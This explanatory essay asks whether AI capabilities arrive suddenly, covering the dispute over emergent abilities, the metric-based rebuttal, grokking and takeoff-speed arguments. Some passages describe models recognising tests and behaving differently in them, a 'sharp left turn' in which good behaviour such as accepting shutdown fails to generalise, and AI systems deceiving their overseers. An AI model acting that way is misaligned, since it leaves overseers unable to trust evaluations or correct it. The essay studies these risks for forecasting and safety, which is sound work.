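# Sudden gains in AI capability and the limits of forecasting from present harms

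## Why sudden gains would make present harms a poor guide

Sudden gains in AI capability are increases in what artificial intelligence systems can do that arrive with little warning from earlier, weaker systems. They matter to forecasters because many forecasts of AI harm start from harm already on record. An analyst collects incidents (scams written by chatbots, bad advice, break-ins with AI tools), looks for a trend and extends it. Road-safety agencies work this way, and it serves them well, since next year's crashes will involve much the same cars and drivers as this year's. AI systems change faster than cars do, and a critic can object as follows:

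1. Catastrophic harm from AI requires systems with certain abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks, or certain tendencies, such as deceiving the people who oversee them.
2. Abilities and tendencies of this kind can appear suddenly.
3. Before they appear they cause no harm, so the record of harm holds no trace of them.
4. Therefore nobody can rely on the record of harm for a warning.

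Each premise has to be tested with different evidence. Researchers can test whether catastrophe requires the abilities in question by studying, step by step, what an attack or an escape involves. They can see whether those abilities arrive suddenly by comparing test scores from models of many sizes and from many points in one model's training. They can check whether the record of harm stays empty beforehand by comparing the date a model first showed an ability in the laboratory with the date of the first related harm outside it.

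The second premise claims only that sudden gains are possible, so it supports only the modest conclusion that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. How weak depends on how likely sudden gains are. Suppose an analyst thinks some dangerous ability is equally likely to be one year away or ten years away. If such abilities grow gradually, there might be a 90% chance of seeing lesser harms when the ability is one year away, and no chance when it is ten years away. A clean record then lowers the one-year probability from 50% to 9%. If such abilities arrive suddenly, a clean record is equally likely in both cases, and the probability stays at 50%. An analyst who gives even odds to gradual and sudden growth ends up at about 35%. These figures are invented, but anyone reassured by a clean record is relying on some estimate of this kind.

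### How developers build and test language models

Most of the evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nobody enters facts or skills by hand. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers learn what a model can do by testing it after training.

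A model's loss is its average prediction error. Scale means the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Loss falls regularly with scale. Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about the same proportion, so the points lie close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that this regularity makes large models a safer investment, because a developer can work out the loss of a bigger model before paying for it. It is much harder to work out what the bigger model will be able to do.

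After training a model to predict text, developers post-train it. They fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A trend based on model size alone therefore misses part of the growth. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They measure models and checkpoints with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

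### Capability, propensity and harm

Manipulation shows why a model's test results can differ from its record of harm. Its capability is how well it changes people's minds when asked to, its propensity is how often it tries to do so unasked, and the realised harm is how many people it has misled. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated text can change beliefs as effectively as human-written text in experiments, while real-world manipulation with AI is documented but not yet widespread. Someone who looked only at recorded incidents would therefore underestimate the capability.

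Observed harm can lag behind capability even without a sudden gain, because it also depends on people wanting to misuse a model, their access to it, their targets' defences, and someone noticing and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which capabilities change faster than evidence about their effects accumulates, and both acting early and waiting for proof have drawbacks. Direct tests are quicker, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice. The problem is worse when testing what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

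### Five senses of "sudden"

People who argue about sudden gains often mean different things by the word. An invented example helps to separate them. Suppose that each doubling of training computation triples a model's odds of completing some task:

| Training computation (relative) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1% | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

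This gain is gradual when measured against training computation. No doubling of computation adds more than 25 percentage points, and a careful observer sees the rise begin well before the model becomes reliable.

How long the climb takes depends on how quickly developers' computing budgets grow. If developers double their computation every six months, going from 1 unit to 64 takes three years. If one of them builds a huge data centre and makes the same increase within a year, the climb takes one year. Progress can therefore be smooth and still fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about forecasts by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

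The same gain can be abrupt between one release and the next. If a company releases a model of size 1 and then one of size 64, the public sees performance jump from 1% to 90%, even if the company's own staff trained every size in between.

A gain can also be sudden within a single training run. Suppose the largest model trains for 90 days at a constant rate and its success rate depends only on the computation spent so far. Its success rate passes 1% on the second day and reaches 50% three weeks later. Some real runs improve more abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues mention "grokking", in which a model training on an algorithmic task suddenly becomes good at it.

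Lastly, a gain may look sudden only because an observer tested too few models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that the published evidence on language models rests on about five models spread across many orders of magnitude of scale, which makes a smooth but steep curve look like a break. An observer can also miss an ability by testing it badly. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which can greatly improve its mathematics without further training. To someone who had tested only the plain question, the improvement would look like a jump in ability, even though the model had not changed.

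A record of public harm depends mostly on release dates and calendar time, because a model that stays in the laboratory has few chances to hurt anyone outside it. A developer who tests every checkpoint might therefore have months of warning about a gain that appears in incident records all at once.

### The dispute over warning signs

Researchers disagreed about how much warning to expect well before they had many such curves to study. They were debating the "takeoff", the period in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full breadth of human ability, would transform the world.

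Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a 1968 experiment in which students answered a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing about it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under the door, but people act on it because they know everyone else has heard it too, so they don't risk looking foolish by leaving. He expects no equivalent alarm for AGI, because there might be signs that it was close, but experts could dispute every one of them until the end. Even the people closest to a breakthrough tend to misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one.

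The two cases support the claim that a breakthrough feels about as distant to an expert two years beforehand as it does fifty years beforehand. This would hold even if progress were smooth, so long as nobody could tell which signs mattered. Two hand-picked cases cannot show the broader claim that breakthroughs usually come earlier than experts expect, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when the true figure was fifty years.

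Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, makes a stronger prediction, about propensity as well as capability. Soares expects that an AI system will at some point begin to work well far outside the situations it was trained on, but that its good behaviour will not carry over. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to reproduce, but once they could reason well enough to pursue that end deliberately, they invented contraception instead. Before the turn, an AI system might accept shutdown, answer moral questions correctly and improve on every measure of good conduct. If Soares is right, this record would be worse than no record, because it would give developers a false sense of security.

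Soares concedes that the view is hard to test because most of the advance evidence it predicts has already appeared, so people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. Soares also names observations that would count against it, including AI systems passing major capability thresholds without such a turn. The essay states the position more than it argues for it, and it relies heavily on the single case of human evolution.

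In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expected more gradual gains. He argued that a cruder version of any technology comes first because it is easier to build, and that a cruder AGI would have almost as big an impact as AGI itself. Weaker systems would therefore have transformed the world before the strongest arrived. His testable version of this prediction is that the world economy will double over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A four-year doubling would still be extremely fast by historical standards.

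Supporters of a fast takeoff reply by comparing chimpanzees with humans. The difference between their brains looks modest, yet only humans build rockets. Christiano thought this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but a weak one, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers will select every intermediate AI system for usefulness. He also named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern, since no cruder version had nearly the same effect.

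According to *MIRI Conversations*, a guide to later debates between Yudkowsky and Christiano, people who expect a fast takeoff should work on the technical problem of controlling AI without waiting for the risks to become more obvious. Those who expect a slow takeoff should put more effort into building institutions, because the situation will look very different by the time it matters. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* collects reasons to expect discontinuous progress, but it also describes AI taking over the world without a step change in anything as possible, though seemingly less likely.

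Even if Christiano is right that progress will be gradual, the record of harms may not provide a warning. The precursors in *Takeoff speeds* are useful systems that change the economy. An ability can be useful for years in cruder forms that do little damage, and an attack that fails at its last step may leave no victims to count. Gradual progress gives warning to people who watch capabilities, but to people who count harms only if the cruder versions do harm too.

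### From physics to language models

The idea that more of the same can produce something new is older than the dispute about AI. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) argued that nobody can understand a large collection of particles by simply extrapolating from the behaviour of a few. New properties appear at each level of complexity, and each level needs its own research. In Anderson's most striking example, physicists took thirty years to explain superconductivity after they had every fundamental law they needed.

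Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the idea to AI. In an essay that CSET dates to 2022, he defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale" and credited Anderson as the inspiration. In the literature on language models, the word soon came to mean a sudden and unpredictable jump in performance. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that the study of complex systems uses the word differently. Emergence there doesn't require abrupt change, only that a system's behaviour can be described in a new and simpler way, as the flow of a liquid can be described without reference to its molecules. An ability can therefore be emergent in Anderson's sense even if it arrives gradually.

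In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published measurements that bear on this question. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. To explain how accuracy could rise so sharply while loss fell smoothly, they compared loss to a seasonal average, which is steady, and performance on a single task to one day's weather, which varies. However, their figures include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the data cannot show whether accuracy jumped abruptly or climbed steeply between those sizes.

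The same researchers also studied harmful behaviour. The toxicity of model outputs, meaning rude or disrespectful language, rose smoothly with size, so a forecaster with access only to small models could have predicted it. The researchers also asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task that they think no language model should perform. Accuracy rose with size, and the largest model reached 63%, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt mentioned race, that model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white ones, against 1.92 times for COMPAS. No incident report could have revealed this ability, because no one had yet used the models that way. Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected many more jumps like the one in adding numbers and called them "emergent abilities".

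## The 2022 claim of emergent abilities and the measurement rebuttal

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used test results published by other teams and trained no models of their own. They plotted the scores against the computation used for training and picked out the tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while large ones did much better. They call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models".

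Taken literally, the definition also covers slow improvement. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* compares it to saying that a professional basketball player has abilities the same person lacked at age five. Wei and colleagues meant something narrower. On their graphs, the score stays flat, near the level of random guessing, until models reach a certain size, and then climbs steeply. Extending the flat part of the line would not have predicted the climb.

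### Where scores left chance level

The data came mainly from six families of models, each a set of similar models that one developer built in different sizes. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA in thirteen, from 2.1 million to 137 billion. DeepMind's Gopher, DeepMind's Chinchilla and a family from Anthropic came in four sizes each, and Google's PaLM in three. In most of the tests, the models had no special training for the task. The prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a new question, a method called few-shot prompting.

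| Task | Family | Largest size near chance | Next size, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion |
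| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion |

The size gaps between neighbouring models limit how precisely a jump can be located. Gopher's score on MMLU could have risen at any point over a fortyfold increase in size, because nobody trained a model in between. The arithmetic results are more precise, since GPT-3 rose above chance within a single doubling in size. But it was still far from mastering arithmetic at that point. In the addition results that Ganguli and colleagues published, most of the improvement came after 13 billion parameters.

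Results on the Word in Context benchmark show that experts can badly misjudge why performance isn't improving with scale. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the training computation.

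Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a test collection built by hundreds of researchers, and labelled 67 of them emergent. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped, and fewer jumps in arithmetic and mathematics than they expected. The model size at which an ability appeared was not fixed either. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, both more than twice its size, did not. The likely reasons include better training data and a different way of splitting up numbers. A regulator who had set a size threshold for these abilities at the point where GPT-3 failed would therefore have set it too high for PaLM.

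### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues already suspected that some of the jumps came from the scoring. They wrote that a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer could hide steady improvement. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks on LaMDA and found that the loss on the correct answers, which falls as a model improves, was falling even at sizes where the score was still at chance. But they could not use the loss to work out when the score would rise, and they thought scoring was at best part of the explanation.

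Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a mathematical model. It concerns tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes one at a time. For simplicity, let each digit of a number be one token. The derivation has three steps:

1. The loss on each token falls as a power of model size N, so loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one.
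2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The chance of getting one token right is therefore p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1.
3. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p).

The effect appears in an example with five-digit answers, where the loss halves whenever the model becomes four times larger. The numbers are invented but follow the formula exactly.

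| Model size (relative) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per digit | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Chance that one digit is right, p | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Exact match, p^5 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 8% | 29% | 54% | 73% |
| Expected wrong digits, 5(1 − p) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The average number of wrong digits, shown in the last row, falls from the start. The first fourfold increase in size removes more than one wrong digit from the average answer, yet exact match rises by less than a percentage point. Between sizes 16 and 256, exact match rises from 8% to 54%, while the number of wrong digits keeps falling without a similar jump.

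Poor measurement makes the leap look even sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next would have about an even chance of scoring zero too. If the developer then skipped to size 256, the published graph would probably show scores of zero, zero and 54%. Schaeffer and colleagues name these same causes: a metric that distorts gradual change, too few questions to detect rare successes, and too few large models.

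If the formula holds, the leap is also predictable. A forecaster who measured the loss at sizes 1, 4 and 16 would see it halve each time, expect a loss of 0.125 at size 256, and so predict an exact-match score of 54%. The formula's weak point is its assumption that the digits are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is false but use as an approximation. A failure to carry a one, for instance, may make several digits wrong together.

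### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the explanation on arithmetic, using four models from the GPT-3 family with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped suddenly as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, performance improved gradually. With larger test sets, even the small models scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L implies.

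Only the scoring changed, so the comparison isolates its effect. It is weaker evidence that performance improves smoothly with model size. The four points fit a smooth curve, but the largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, and a jump between those two sizes can't be ruled out.

In a broader survey of BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most five of the collection's 39 preferred metrics produced anything that looked like emergence. Over 92% of the cases on Wei's hand-made list of emergent tasks came from two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The latter awards a point if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. For several LaMDA tasks, they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which penalises a model by the squared distance between its probabilities and the truth, and the jumps in LaMDA's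 scores disappeared. For example, if a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 30% to 45%, the Brier score improves but the multiple-choice grade stays at zero.

The significance of the 92% figure depends on how common the two metrics are. If most BIG-Bench tasks use them, most jumps would occur under them whatever the cause. The multiple-choice explanation is also incomplete. A single question flips from wrong to right once the model rates the correct option above the others, but the score on a whole test jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model size, and the explanation doesn't account for that.

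Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the pictures whose error fell below a fixed cut-off, larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They produced a similar jump with handwritten characters by giving a model credit only if it classified every character in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create the appearance of a jump, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model.

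Schaeffer and colleagues softened the conclusion of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) between the preprint and the final version. In the preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the final version, presented at the NeurIPS conference, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They add in both versions that language models may still have emergent abilities, and in the final one they allow that some might appear abruptly.

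### Objections from Wei and from Berti and colleagues

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match often measures what people want to know. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and a poor measure of whether the model can add. Wei agreed that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it let people predict the exact-match score in advance, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its computation, whereas Wei thought some abilities could not be predicted even from a model with half the computation.

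Wei's point about usefulness doesn't conflict with the mathematics, since a forecaster can track the number of wrong digits and still care only about fully correct answers. The point about prediction is more damaging to the rebuttal, because Schaeffer and colleagues explained jumps that were already known. CSET notes that they devised their alternative measures only after others had found the jumps.

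Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute the rebuttal's evidence in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability at all. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, so an answer of 2,724 is wrong by 7,000 but needs only one edit. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graphs for the larger test sets, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as one from 1% to 10%. This axis is sensible for showing that small models score above zero, but it obscures how much the rise from 10% to 100% matters to anyone who depends on the answers.

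Their best criticism concerns the "emergence score", the formula behind the finding that at most five metrics showed jumps. For a family that improves with size, the score is the difference between its best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model to the next. More exactly, the divisor is the square root of the median squared change. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%:

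- The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, and their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900.
- The median square is 100, and its square root is 10.
- The best and worst results differ by 85 points, so the emergence score is 85 / 10 = 8.5.

According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's team counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. For scores measured in percentages, the typical change must then be less than one point, so a family qualifies only if its scores barely change before they jump. The invented family falls far short of this threshold, but someone who saw scores of 5%, 10% and 20% and expected another doubling would have wrongly predicted 40%. A safety team would want to know about that error. This objection doesn't affect the 92% figure, which is based on Wei's hand-made list rather than the emergence score.

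Berti and colleagues also name four tasks on which, they say, performance jumps even under metrics that give partial credit: modified arithmetic, identifying chemical elements, translating French into English, and transliterating words from the phonetic alphabet. Two of these examples are weak. Wei and colleagues classed the chemical elements task as improving smoothly. The jump in translation appears under BLEU, which scores a text by the short runs of words it shares with a reference translation. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU fell sharply after a slight rise in the error rate, so a jump under BLEU is weak evidence against their argument. Phonetic transliteration is the strongest example, because Wei and colleagues also found a large kink in the loss, which has no threshold for a correct answer.

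The strongest evidence against a pure measurement effect came later, when *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reported abrupt changes or split results under continuous metrics. Some newer evidence supports the measurement explanation. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition seen in the 2022 graphs. The collections mix many families, though, and the PaLM results suggest that families cross a threshold at different sizes, in which case sharp jumps in individual families would average out to a gradual rise.

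Another explanation is that the jumps are real but come from one skill, learning from examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues also summarise, tested four model families on 22 tasks without worked examples, and almost all of the emergent abilities disappeared. On this view, large models had become good at learning from examples, which raised many scores together. That would help explain why so many questions go from wrong to right at about the same model size. It would also make the 67 emergent tasks in BIG-Bench less alarming, since they might reflect one surprise rather than 67. But a general skill that improves dozens of tasks at once is no easier to predict from the flat scores of small models.

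### Whether a jump is what "emergence" means

Krakauer and colleagues think that graphs of test scores cannot settle the dispute for either side. Since emergence for them means that a system has gained a new and simpler description, they look for a change inside the network. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in a real case:

- Adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
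- The system passes through a rapid change of phase, as water does when it freezes.
- The model builds compressed representations and uses them.
- It finds a new set of basic units, a kind of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

They set a higher bar for emergence in language models than in water or crystals. When simple molecules form a liquid, nobody directs each molecule. Training, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a language model individually, using text that already contains an enormous amount of human knowledge, so it might have built an impressive ability piece by piece. They compare this to a computer program that fails until a programmer writes the last part. The program's performance then jumps, but they would not call the result emergent.

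Their leading example of the evidence they want doesn't involve making a model larger. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. Even this example is uncertain, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network uses it to choose moves is weak.

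This is reasonable as a proposal about scientific language, and it shows how little either team knew about what happened inside the models, but it is less useful for forecasting. If a program can break into a bank only once its missing last part is written, the threat to the bank is the same whether or not the jump in ability counts as emergence. The proposal would have practical value if researchers could find such internal changes before test scores move, because that would provide a warning they can't get from the scores.

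### What the measurement result leaves open

Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that on the arithmetic tasks, the number of errors fell gradually while exact-match accuracy rose suddenly. For a handful of LaMDA tasks, they showed that a continuous score removes the jump. They also showed that test scores can rise steeply while the underlying ability improves steadily, so it is a mistake to infer a sudden change inside a model from an all-or-nothing score alone.

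Other cases remain open, partly because several of the model families were private and outsiders could not rescore their answers. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks and 40 metrics, and researchers had run some ten model families on it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that with so many combinations, a few might jump by chance, but neither team worked out how many. The rebuttal also gives no rule for predicting which tasks will jump. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li says that in this sense the abilities "are still unpredictable".

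Arithmetic also suits the method unusually well, because every question has one correct answer and every digit is right or wrong. Most dangerous abilities are harder to score. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams, some with access to a language model, spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks that the researchers then scored. A good plan has no single correct text, so nobody can count its wrong tokens, and CSET doubts that a continuous measure of the model's help would be easy to devise. A ReFORM Reading Group presentation at Stanford, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), raises the broader possibility that many abilities people care about are not smooth functions of the chance of getting each token right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

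### From a result about metrics to reassurance about danger

Wei and colleagues had warned that risks might emerge in the same way as abilities, and that future models could bring risks such as inadvertent deception. Some readers took the rebuttal as an answer to that warning. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), the university's summary of the research, opens with the fear that a bigger model might turn out to be malevolent, and reports Schaeffer's view that this concern can perhaps be dismissed. It ends with the claim that nobody need worry about stumbling onto AGI. Schaeffer says there that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

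In December 2023 the leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the director of NIST, the American standards agency, about its new AI safety institute. Members of both parties signed the letter (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). CSET quotes the committee as writing that the 2022 paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". The final version of the rebuttal made a much narrower claim, which covered only some of the reported abilities.

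In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng extends the result to deception. He describes a game of hide-and-seek in which a five-year-old coached a three-year-old to lie about her hiding place, whispering loudly enough for Ng to hear. He argues that AI systems will likewise learn deception gradually and clumsily, so people who keep testing them will have "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

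The rebuttal's experiments covered arithmetic, some BIG-Bench tasks and small image models, but not deception, hacking or any other dangerous ability. Ng's conclusion follows only if dangerous abilities also have a gradual component, someone identifies and measures it in weaker models, and enough time passes between the first signs and the finished ability. Ng does make continued testing a condition. Enough time is harder to ensure, because an ability that improves smoothly with model size can still improve quickly over time.

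## Jumps that remain when the metric is changed

In several experiments, gains stayed sudden after researchers switched from all-or-nothing scoring to a continuous metric, so the scoring does not explain every sudden gain. Most of these experiments use small models or artificial tasks, because researchers can train a small model hundreds of times and inspect every part of it. They show that real jumps can happen, but are weaker evidence of how often jumps happen in the largest systems.

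### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. Size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, since a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints from each run on twelve datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

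On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese examination called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which began to rise above chance at the same loss as accuracy did. The other was the Brier score, the metric under which Schaeffer and colleagues had made the jumps in some LaMDA tasks disappear. It did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers. On questions with four options:

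- A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% is right a quarter of the time. Its squared errors add up to 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, so its average score is 1.5.
- A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question.

The second model's score is twice as good, although neither model has used the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge of the answers, and the models scored below 0.75 only once the loss had passed the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect the same thing happened in the LaMDA results, where, by their estimate, only the largest model beat guessing.

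Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the result is a bend in the curve more than a leap. A developer who tested every checkpoint would have seen the climb begin, but could not have predicted it from the flat part of the curve. Another developer cannot simply reuse the figure of 2.2, because loss also depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

The bend may also come from the test format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* attributes jumps on MMLU mainly to models learning the multiple-choice format. A model that has learned a fact but cannot match it to the right letter will score poorly under any metric based on the letters, continuous or not. This explanation doesn't cover the word problems, which have no answer options, but Du and colleagues scored those only by exact match.

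### Identical models with different outcomes

Developers usually train only one large model of each size, so they rarely learn how much of its performance is due to luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models many times, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. For one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

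With 200 seeds for each model size, the results at many sizes fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others had not. As the models grew, more of them landed in the successful cluster. An invented example shows why the same data can look smooth or sudden. Suppose that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one scores zero:

| Model size | Small | Medium | Large | Very large |
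|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Average score over many runs | 9% | 27% | 54% | 81% |
| Most likely score of a single run | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

A team that trains one model of each size will probably see a jump from 0% to 90%, even though the average over many runs improves steadily.

Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure and still found both. For each sum, they took the loss on the token the model predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all the sums. They chose the worst token because a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, and an average over all the digits would hide that error.

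The researchers also tested a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they made 80 copies, reset the top of each to random values, and continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, they split into one group near zero, which failed to answer in the required form, and another at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, every copy scored around chance or better. The loss on the MMLU answers also split at 10%, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on ordinary training text formed one smooth peak across the copies, so a developer watching only that loss would have seen no sign of the split.

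The Qwen copies shared almost all of their earlier training, so they are a weak substitute for independent runs. Evidence from complete training runs suggests a smaller role for luck. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes a 2025 comparison by van der Wal and colleagues. In that comparison, abilities generally appeared at similar stages whatever the random seed, although some runs differed substantially.

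When luck affects whether a model learns a skill, one model's failure is poor evidence that others of its size can't learn it. In the addition experiments, some models succeeded at sizes where most still failed, so a laboratory that trained many small models could get a warning that it would miss by training only one. But that warning would be limited, because the cluster of successful models appeared abruptly at three layers.

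### Sudden learning within one training run

Grokking is a dramatic example of a jump during training. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in *Grokking* (2022), in networks that learned modular arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around at 97 as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The researchers trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on half of all possible division problems, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol. Within 1,000 training steps, the network was almost perfect on those problems. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to master that half.

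Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Tracking a continuous metric would have strengthened that conclusion, because the loss on the unseen problems rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it began to fall.

Many researchers doubt that grokking matters in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that it occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets, that researchers have had to induce it elsewhere by greatly increasing the size of the starting parameters, and that it often looks striking only because of the choice of metric. The original results support the first point. When Power and colleagues trained their networks on more of the problems, performance on the training problems and on unseen ones improved more nearly together.

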